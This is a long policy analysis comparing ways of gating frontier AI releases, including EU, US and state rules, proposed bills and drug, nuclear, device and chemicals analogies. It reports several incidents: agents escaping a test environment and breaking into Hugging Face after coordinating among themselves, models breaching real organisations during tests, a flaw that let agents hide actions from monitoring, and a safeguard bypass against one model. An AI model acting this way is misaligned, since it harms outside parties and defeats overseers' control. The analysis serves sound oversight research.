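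The company bears the burden of proof. An official who has doubts can withhold the filing, and the company earns nothing from the public while it waits. After launch, the authorities can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act of 2024, a system is generally high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. Before selling it, the provider must identify the risks, reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance, but the Act lets the provider choose the thresholds.

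For most of the listed uses, the provider does its own conformity assessment and signs a declaration, like the maker of a low-risk medical device. Some biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces or other physical traits, need an outside certifier. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure. Once a system is on sale, a national authority can order the provider to correct or withdraw it, even if it meets every requirement, but only after finding that it presents a risk. Most doubtful systems will therefore reach customers unless the provider holds them back.

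The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to the National Law Review. Until 2 December 2027, a company can sell a program that ranks job applicants without putting it through the Act's conformity assessment.

### The developer's own finding under the Code of Practice

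M would probably not count as high-risk, because its maker sells it for general office work. The model inside it falls under a separate part of the Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure. The developer must also evaluate the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

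The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how to comply. Its safety chapter requires developers to consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer defines tiers of risk and states which tier would be unacceptable. It then tests the model, leaves a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer should not release the model until further safeguards make the risk acceptable.

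For M, the developer might define the first tier of cyber risk as exploiting flaws that are already public, and the second as breaking into well-defended networks unaided. If it rules out releasing a second-tier model, and M succeeds against one practice network in fifty, the developer must decide whether M has reached that tier or only come close. A cautious developer would hold M back, but a less cautious one could argue that the practice network was poorly defended and put M on sale without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

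The developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its reasoning, normally by the time of release. The AI Office does not approve the report. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before August it relied more on cooperation. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, which had worried officials in Brussels since April.

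Under the Code, inconclusive evidence counts against release, but in practice the company that wants to release the model interprets the evidence, and the Commission has to build its own case if it disagrees.

### The American order of 2 June 2026

The day after that agreement, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on testing frontier models for their ability to attack computers. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified set of tests and a voluntary framework for government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. That sharing may happen well before public release.

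Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier plan was for 90 days and warns that developers might find it risky to stay out of the voluntary framework. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes the White House's explanation that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

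The order sets no standard for release. Its classified threshold identifies the models dangerous enough to be worth testing, so a developer could learn that its model was covered without learning what would make it safe enough to sell. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities. They might show that M could break into a hospital, but the order doesn't require anyone to estimate how often M would do so unprompted.

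### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June

Ten days later the government stopped two models that were already in use. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 was a related, more capable model. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody.

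*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the trouble began when security researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said this had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It had received only verbal evidence, and the letter did not explain the government's concern. TechCentral adds that in one case Fable also wrote code to exploit a flaw.

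Anthropic is an interested party, and outsiders cannot check its account against the government's evidence. But one of its arguments does not depend on the details. The company doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such tricks, and said that a rule removing a model whenever someone found a narrow one would therefore "essentially halt all new model deployments". The FDA weighs a drug's side effects against its benefits, but the government published no such comparison for Fable.

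The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 30 June, and the company began restoring access the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic while the controls were in place to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

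The legal basis was doubtful. Export law covers sending software abroad or showing controlled technology to a foreigner, but a customer who types a question into a model on an American server never receives the software. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that makes this point. Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave the government this power and that Congress must clearly authorise such an important decision. The Supreme Court had struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February after a similar argument.

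### Licensing without published standards

Several commentators concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "a licensing system in disguise" and considered it worse than open licensing. Cato dislikes drug-style approval for AI, but pointed out that a formal regulator has to give technical reasons, follow a procedure set by Congress, and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

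Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and has since joined OpenAI, made a similar complaint in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence, and that officials without a standard would refuse every request. That prediction was too pessimistic, since Fable returned within days. But it returned after private talks, so the next developer still had no published requirements to follow. Ball also noted that developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day suspension takes up about 15% of it.

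The administration could reply that it never required anyone to apply before release, and Fable had indeed gone on sale without permission. There is also a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because publishing a way to defeat safeguards would help attackers, and developers who knew the test questions could train their models to pass. Neither point explains why the government couldn't describe its concern to Anthropic in confidence.

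"Licensing" is accurate for the June letter, which required a licence, but the wider arrangement lacks required tests, which are half of what Carpenter and Ezell thought made approval regulation work. In June the government used a veto without having required any tests, so a company could not prepare the evidence that would satisfy it. Cato predicts that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will face retaliation. The Fable case does little to support that prediction, because Anthropic says the government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. The case suggests instead that taking part gives a developer no protection.

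The evidence in this case was disputed, and Anthropic lost. The government did not have to show an independent body that Fable was dangerous, and there was no agreed way for Anthropic to show that it was safe.

### State laws

American states have mostly avoided giving anyone the power to block a model's release. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can fine a developer for breaking the framework it wrote, but the law gives no official the power to block a release on the ground that the evidence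 of safety is weak.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules. It argues that companies hold most of the technical knowledge and that a premature standard might be hard to change. The guide accepts that regulation should not stop at SB 53, and that California needs a stronger system for checking what companies report.

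New York passed a similar law in late 2025, which takes effect in January 2027. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 315, would also require outside audits. The state Senate approved it by 52 votes to 5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The bill applies only to developers with revenues above $500 million, though a lobbyist for start-ups objected that small companies could not afford the audits. An audit can reveal that a company has not followed its framework, but it cannot keep a model off the market if the framework itself is too weak.

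*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed and that the laws which passed largely required what companies already did. Compliance therefore costs little, but the laws also have little effect on a developer that would have behaved well anyway.

### What the companies propose

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going beyond transparency in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release.

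Amodei leaves the burden of proof unclear. He writes that officials should block a model that does not "meet high standards of safety", which would put the burden on the developer, as aviation law does. But his list of powers lets the government act only when someone has determined that the model presents unacceptable risks. If testers cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, the first rule would block its release, while the second would allow it.

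Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a different plan in July. According to TechCentral, he proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would pay for it, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every model, whether American or foreign, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

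The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. With only one body, developers could not take their business to a more lenient one, as medical device makers can in Europe. But the first stage has no penalty for refusing. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, said that when compliance is voluntary, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". It is unclear from the plan how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Under the plan, the government could still use export controls again.

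Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency, and he would put the burden of proof on the government. The agency would review models for 30 days before release and could impose a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review. The order would lapse unless the agency produced an independently validated finding on time. Remedies would vary with the severity of the problem, so a narrow way around the safeguards might lead to a patch and closer monitoring. Under these rules Fable would probably have stayed online with a repair, but a model with a serious, unproven danger would also stay online.

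### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, also published in June, set out more detailed options (Anthropic, 2026). It proposed covering developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under one option, an agency could seek to stop further releases if a required evaluation was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, so missing evidence would count against the developer. The agency could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe, but it could not rely on its own view of the danger.

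By October Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. The version reported in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* is narrower, and would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no other federal agency could suspend it.

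Even if an evaluator of Model M predicted the £200 million break-in exactly, the government could not stop the release on that ground, because the loss would be well under the $1 billion threshold. The government would have to show that the same flaw could soon cause a much larger loss. If the evidence left the judge unsure, M would go on sale.

A judge is a good safeguard against officials who want to punish a company they dislike, and Anthropic has reason to want one because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in March. But judges have no special ability to assess AI models, and the company would know far more about its model than the government lawyers opposing it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the main House bill. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that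 states should keep their full powers unless Congress passed a strong federal law.

### The bills in Congress

That House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary would not need a judge's approval first but would need that finding, so a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous could still be developed, released or used.

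A draft by a group in the Senate would impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under Slabe's criminal offence, a company would have to prove much the same thing, but only after a disaster. The draft would also let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A developer could take reasonable steps and still produce an unsafe model, so the draft would need to specify carefully how proof of those steps affects the power to block. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

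Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a simpler rule on 16 September. His AI Emergency Button Act would let a company sell an advanced model only if the company could shut it down. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's objection that the rule might cover search engines and software for doctors. Under Kennedy's bill, the company would decide whether to use the switch, and the switch would limit the damage only if somebody noticed the problem in time.

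An older bill, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Energy Department for testing. A company could not deploy the model without complying with the testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Compliance includes handing over code, training data and the model's weights on request. As with European chemicals registration, the bill would not require anyone to find the product safe before its release.

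The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until Congress set up a new federal department. Companies would then need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and the department's approval before deploying each one. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

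This bill is the closest to drug approval, but it is stricter, since a drug company does not need permission to begin laboratory research. Its scope depends largely on how it defines superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include being able to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. Some existing agents have already broken into secured systems. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would cover models that few people would call superintelligent.

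Other members want to give victims a remedy after harm. Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy and the CLAIM Act from Trahan, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Either could operate alongside a pre-market regime.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 of the 100 senators (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

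### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

The table lists the company as the loser if doubt keeps its model off the market, and the government as the loser if the model can go on sale or stay on sale until officials prove it is dangerous.

| Who loses | System and status | Before release | Standard | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The company** | China's filing rules (in force) | Tests, then an accepted filing | Published pass rates, such as 90% acceptable answers | Cyberspace authorities |
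| | Sanders-Casar bill (in committee) | Authorisation to develop, then approval to deploy | For the new department to set | The department |
| | Hassabis's standards body, second stage (proposal) | A pass in the body's tests | For the body to set | The body, by withholding a pass |
| | US export controls as used in June 2026 (lifted) | Nothing | None published | Commerce Department |
| **Whichever side the developer's own judgement favours** | EU high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider | Residual risk judged acceptable | National authorities, after a finding |
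| | EU general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | Evaluation; under the Code, a finding that the risk is acceptable | Criteria the developer sets | The Commission |
| **Unclear** | Amodei's aviation-style agency (proposal) | Third-party tests | "High standards of safety", or no unacceptable risk | The government |
| | Senate duty-of-care draft (stalled) | Proof of reasonable steps if the commerce secretary asks | Reasonable care | The federal government |
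| **The government** | US order of 2 June 2026 (in force) | Nothing compulsory | None for release | Nobody, under the order |
| | California's SB 53 (in force) | A published framework and model report | The developer's own framework | Nobody, on grounds of weak evidence |
| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not passed) | Participation in federal tests | Compliance with the programme | The federal government, for non-compliance |
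| | FRONTIER Act (being rewritten) | Safety assessments and audits | Imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary |
| | Rasser's review agency (proposal) | A 30-day review | An independently validated finding | The agency, subject to the courts |
| | Anthropic's draft bill (not introduced) | Tests and published reports | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

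## What the four regimes would demand of a frontier AI release

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose early work helped make modern AI possible, called for an AI approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. According to Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, he said that convincing the FDA that a drug is safe can cost about $1 billion, and that AI needed at least that kind of scrutiny. In May the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had already compared a planned security review of AI models to drug approval, Rasser notes.

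Drug approval is one of several regimes lawmakers could copy, and each would lead to a different decision on model M, the invented AI agent. Its developer expects a billion sessions a year, each worth a combined 10 pence to the company and its customers. In 3 million test sessions, M has never tried to break into anyone's computers. With ordinary safeguards, it would break in about once a year and do £200 million of harm, but nobody knows that when the developer applies.

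### A drug-type application

A regulator that followed the drug model would let M out in stages. It would start with closed tests on a sealed network, then allow a few vetted customers, then a larger group, and finally everyone. Suppose each stage has ten times as many sessions as the one before. By the rule of three, *n* sessions without a break-in leave a possible rate of up to 3/*n*, so the expected number in the next stage could be as high as

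10*n* × 3/*n* = 30 break-ins,

however large *n* is. A clean stage is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean. Staging helps mainly because the regulator can stop the trial after the first break-in, and that depends on somebody noticing it. If M broke in once in a million sessions and customers ran 20 million sessions a week, each week's delay would mean about 20 more victims.

The developer would also have to prove that M is useful for each purpose on its label, but it could do this quickly. To test M on processing invoices, it could assign invoices at random to staff who use M or staff who use the previous model. If the time per invoice has a standard deviation of half the average, a common formula gives 16 × (0.5/0.1)² = 400 invoices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving in time. A real trial would need more, because one person's invoices tend to take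 similar times.

The developer could not show that the benefits outweigh the risk. Its 3 million clean sessions are consistent with a break-in rate of up to 1 in a million, which means up to £200 of expected harm per session against a benefit of 10 pence. The benefit exceeds the expected harm only if M breaks in less than once in 2 billion sessions, and supporting that figure would take 6 billion clean sessions.

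The regulator would therefore refuse general sale. It could still allow restricted use, with M working on customers' own files and having no connection to anyone else's computers. Patients in a drug trial have consented to the risk, but a hospital that M might attack has not, so the restriction would have to stay until the evidence was much better.

### A nuclear-type application

A nuclear regulator would first set a limit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals that borrow from nuclear law, describes a principle called affirmative safety, which requires developers to show that certain risks stay below preset thresholds. Suppose the limit for M is one break-in in ten years, or 1 in 10 billion sessions. Direct testing cannot show that M meets this limit, so the developer would submit the short safety case for M, which multiplies three estimates: how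 often M attempts a break-in, how often the monitor misses an attempt, and how often the network restrictions then fail.

The developer claims that M makes an attempt at most once in a million sessions. An AI regulator might cap this claim at once in 10,000, the level beyond which nuclear assessors distrust claims for software. The estimate would then be

1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100 million sessions,

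or ten break-ins a year at full volume. The regulator could still license M for 10 million sessions a year, at which the expected number is one in ten years. That is 1% of the sales the developer had planned. The regulator could raise the limit as evidence accumulated, much as the reactor near Detroit had to increase its power in steps. Even the smaller licence assumes that the monitor and the network restrictions fail independently, which the developer cannot yet show.

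The developer would then have to keep reducing the risk until the cost became grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Checking every action before it takes effect costs 5 pence a session and, on the estimates used for M's criminal trial, prevents 18 pence of expected harm, so the regulator would insist on it. Having a person approve M's first contact with any outside computer might cost another 10 pence and remove 1.8 of the remaining 2 pence of harm. That cost is 5.6 times the benefit, which falls between the British starting points of two and ten, so the developer and the regulator could argue for some time about this precaution.

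The regulator would also post resident inspectors at the company. Resident inspectors at American reactors have the same access as the plant's employees. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, recommends placing dedicated examiners inside AI developers and adopting hazard levels modelled on those for nuclear sites and disease laboratories.

The closest AI equivalent so far is a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, to which METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified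 this. Staff accompanied them on site, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public summary. The pilot found real problems in three weeks, which is a good argument for inspectors, but a regulator would need people who could stay, check the repairs and report without the company's consent.

### A device-type application

Device law sorts products by intended use. M's developer would describe it as an office assistant. Because that sounds harmless, a European-style regulator might place M in a low class and let the developer sign its own declaration of conformity. The American rule, which starts a new type of device in the highest class, suits M better because nobody knows much about its risks.

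In a higher class, an outside certifier would check M's technical file. The developer could supply most of it, including a hazard analysis, test results, a description of its quality system and a plan for collecting fault reports. Its estimates of how often M might cause harm would be little better than guesses. But ISO 14971, the risk standard for devices, sets no limit on residual risk, and European law judges a device against the state of the art, so a certifier could hardly reject M for lacking evidence that its competitors also lack. M would probably get its certificate and go on general sale.

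Who chooses and pays the certifier also matters. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 partly because developers may choose their own auditors, who need no government licence. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay auditors directly as long as the fee did not depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That condition would prevent developers from paying more for favourable findings, but auditors would still want repeat business, as European device certifiers do.

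Under a 510(k)-type rule, the developer would only have to show that M was as safe as its previous model. Suppose the old model broke in once in a billion sessions and M does so ten times as often, or once in 100 million. There is only about a 3% chance that 3 million test sessions would reveal even one break-in by M. Otherwise, the two models' test records would look the same.

Pre-approved update plans are the part of device law that fits AI best. Such a plan could let the developer retrain M to read invoices more accurately if the monitor still caught at least 99% of a fresh set of staged break-ins. It would exclude any update that gave M new tools or wider internet access. The developer could write such a plan today, but might not predict which small change in training would make M behave differently.

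### A chemicals-type application

A chemicals-type regulator would ask for a file that grew with the amount of use. The steps might be:

- From 1 million sessions a year, a description of the model and the results of standard tests.
- From 10 million, a report by outside testers who had tried to defeat the safeguards.
- From 100 million, staged break-ins to measure the monitor and the network restrictions.
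- From 1 billion, a year's records of limited use, searched for incidents.

M's developer could supply everything except the last item. The developer could ask to omit that item by arguing that records from its previous model already provide the information, as chemical companies do when they rely on tests of a similar substance. The regulator would check within three weeks that the file was complete, and M could then go on sale to everyone without any finding that it was safe.

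This is the easiest of the four applications, and a regulator could learn much from the files. But a scale based on customers would miss a model that the developer uses only internally. Computing power would be a better measure for those models, and a sensible law might use both measures.

European chemicals law also has authorisation, which M would fail. M has no known safe level of use, so any suitable alternative would rule it out. If an older, less capable model processes invoices well enough, the regulator would have to refuse M for invoices even if M were faster. The uncertainty about break-ins is also far too large to meet the standard in the chromium trioxide judgment.

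### The incidents of July and August 2026

All four applications assume that the danger begins when customers get the product. In the summer of 2026 several AI models attacked real organisations while their developers were still testing them.

OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment while the company was measuring how well they could attack computer systems, and they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and that about 700 joined the attack. A research prototype, which OpenAI used only internally and which had fewer safeguards than its public models, led the attack. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were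 responsible until 20 July.

In May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the message board, but the staff on duty let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems at three organisations. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. One model recognised that its target was probably real and carried on, while another stopped. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the earliest case dated from April,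 and two of the organisations had noticed nothing. Slabe notes that Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, more than 40,000 times M's rate in ordinary use. The comparison is crude because Anthropic had told its models to attack something, but it suggests that a test site can be more dangerous to outsiders per session than the finished product.

### Where the first gate belongs

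A check before sale would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, which the company did not sell. It would also have missed one of the three Anthropic models, a research model that the company did not intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A check before sale is still worth having, since sale is when M rises from millions of sessions to a billion, but there must be an earlier check too.

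The regulator could instead review a model before its developer uses it internally. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is sceptical of new AI rules but considers it more practical to evaluate internal models before they help build their successors than to ban self-improving AI, which is hard to define. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. A licensing body could do both. But the summer's attacks happened during evaluations, so this review would also have come too late unless the law counted testing as use.

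If developers needed permission before testing, the regulator could not ask for test results first, so it would have to approve the test site instead. It could require a sealed network, live monitoring and someone with the authority to stop the run, and its own staff could check the seal by trying to reach the internet from inside. That check would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, and if that is right, a safe test site would provide most of the protection the public needs.

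OpenAI instead traced the behaviour to its research environment, where it began more than two months before the attack, and called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios reports that agents in some training runs had received rewards after getting round a restriction. Mark and Scher consider gates at training, publication of a model's weights, and customer access over the internet. OpenAI's findings support a gate before training. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so at the start of training a regulator can judge only the developer's plan and the site's security. Developers also start many training runs that endanger nobody, and waiting for permission each time would slow useful research.

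The first gate should therefore come when a highly capable model first gets tools that might reach an outside network, whether for training or testing. At that point the regulator would approve the site and the monitoring. It would judge the model itself at later gates, before wider internal use and before sale. An inspector on site might also have stopped the OpenAI test on 27 June, but might equally have made the same decision as the staff on duty.

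Inspectors would have trouble understanding what they saw. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that three researchers from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the July attack relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, because reading the records by hand was "completely infeasible" in the time available. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. METR's chief scientist called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

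### Estimates of time, cost and staff

The figures in this part are estimates, and some rest on rough assumptions. One AI analyst told Sky News Arabia that a model is out of date after six months. Dividing each regime's review time by six months gives the share of M's commercial life that a review would take.

| Regime | Review time | Estimated share of a six-month life |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (EU registration) | 3 weeks | 12% |
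| Devices (US 510(k) notice) | 90 days | 50% |
| Drugs (US standard review) | 10 months | 167% |
| Devices (EU certificate, typical) | 13 to 18 months | 217% to 300% |
| Nuclear (US target for new reactors) | 18 months | 300% |

The analyst concluded that models would be obsolete by the time they reached the public. That is true if rivals don't have to wait, and he was thinking of developers in countries without such rules. If every competitor waits equally long, customers lose by getting each generation late, but M is no more obsolete than its rivals when it goes on sale.

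The FDA's fees give a rough idea of what a thorough review costs. For the 2027 financial year the agency charges $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The Federal Register notice for 2026 explains that application fees are meant to supply 20% of the programme's fee revenue, with annual charges supplying the rest. The programme therefore collects about

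5 × $4.6 million = $23 million

for each full-price application. Some of that money pays for work on drugs already on the market, but the FDA also receives taxpayers' money, which this figure leaves out.

The NRC charges $337 an hour for its professional staff (NRC, 2026). At that rate, $23 million buys about 68,000 hours, or 45 people for a year if each spends 1,500 hours on reviews. If five developers each submitted two models a year, the regulator would need about $230 million and 450 reviewers. For comparison, the NRC expected to collect $189.4 million in service fees in 2026, enough to pay for about 375 people on the same assumptions (American Nuclear Society, *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal*, 2026).

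Governments could fund these reviews more easily than they could staff them. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government teams that test AI models, had about 100 technical staff in 2025. On these figures, it could complete two drug-scale reviews a year if it did nothing else. A regulator would also hire from the same small group of experts as the companies it supervised.

Inspectors would cost less. The July attack peaked from a Saturday to a Monday, so inspectors would have to be present at all hours. Staffing one post for all 8,760 hours of the year takes about six people and, at the NRC's rate of $337 an hour, costs about $3 million. The NRC's annual fee for an operating reactor is $5,554,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

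Hinton's $1 billion is a different kind of cost, because the drug company spends most of it on developing and testing the drug. M would produce only £50 million of value in a six-month life (500 million × 10 pence). If testing cost anywhere near $1 billion, M would stay off the market even if it were safe.

### Licence conditions as the standard for procedures

A country could license M and also prosecute its developer for failing to prevent harm. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on money being able to make up for the harm, so only licensing works against a catastrophe. But using licences to require every precaution against smaller harms would be slow, and the threat of prosecution gives the developer a reason to act on dangers the regulator missed.

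A licence can also make prosecution possible. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked did not know about it. If the licence required developers to keep and regularly search records of what their agents did, as Anthropic did voluntarily, prosecutors would depend less on victims.

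The simplest way to link the two designs is to use the licence conditions as the standard for reasonable procedures. If the regulator required M's developer to check every action before it took effect, the court would ask whether the developer had done so. This answers the strongest complaint about the procedures defence, that a company cannot know what a jury will demand. Ziosi and colleagues note that some rules already require developers to record why they went ahead with a release, so the court would also have a written account from before the harm.

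The objection is that licence conditions go out of date, and the company usually learns this before the regulator does. A developer that had met every condition could ignore a new weakness until the licence came up for renewal. Vague conditions, such as a duty to take appropriate steps, would avoid that problem but leave the jury to decide what they meant. A compromise is to treat a breach as proof that the procedures were inadequate, but compliance only as evidence that they were adequate.

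### An offence of misleading the regulator

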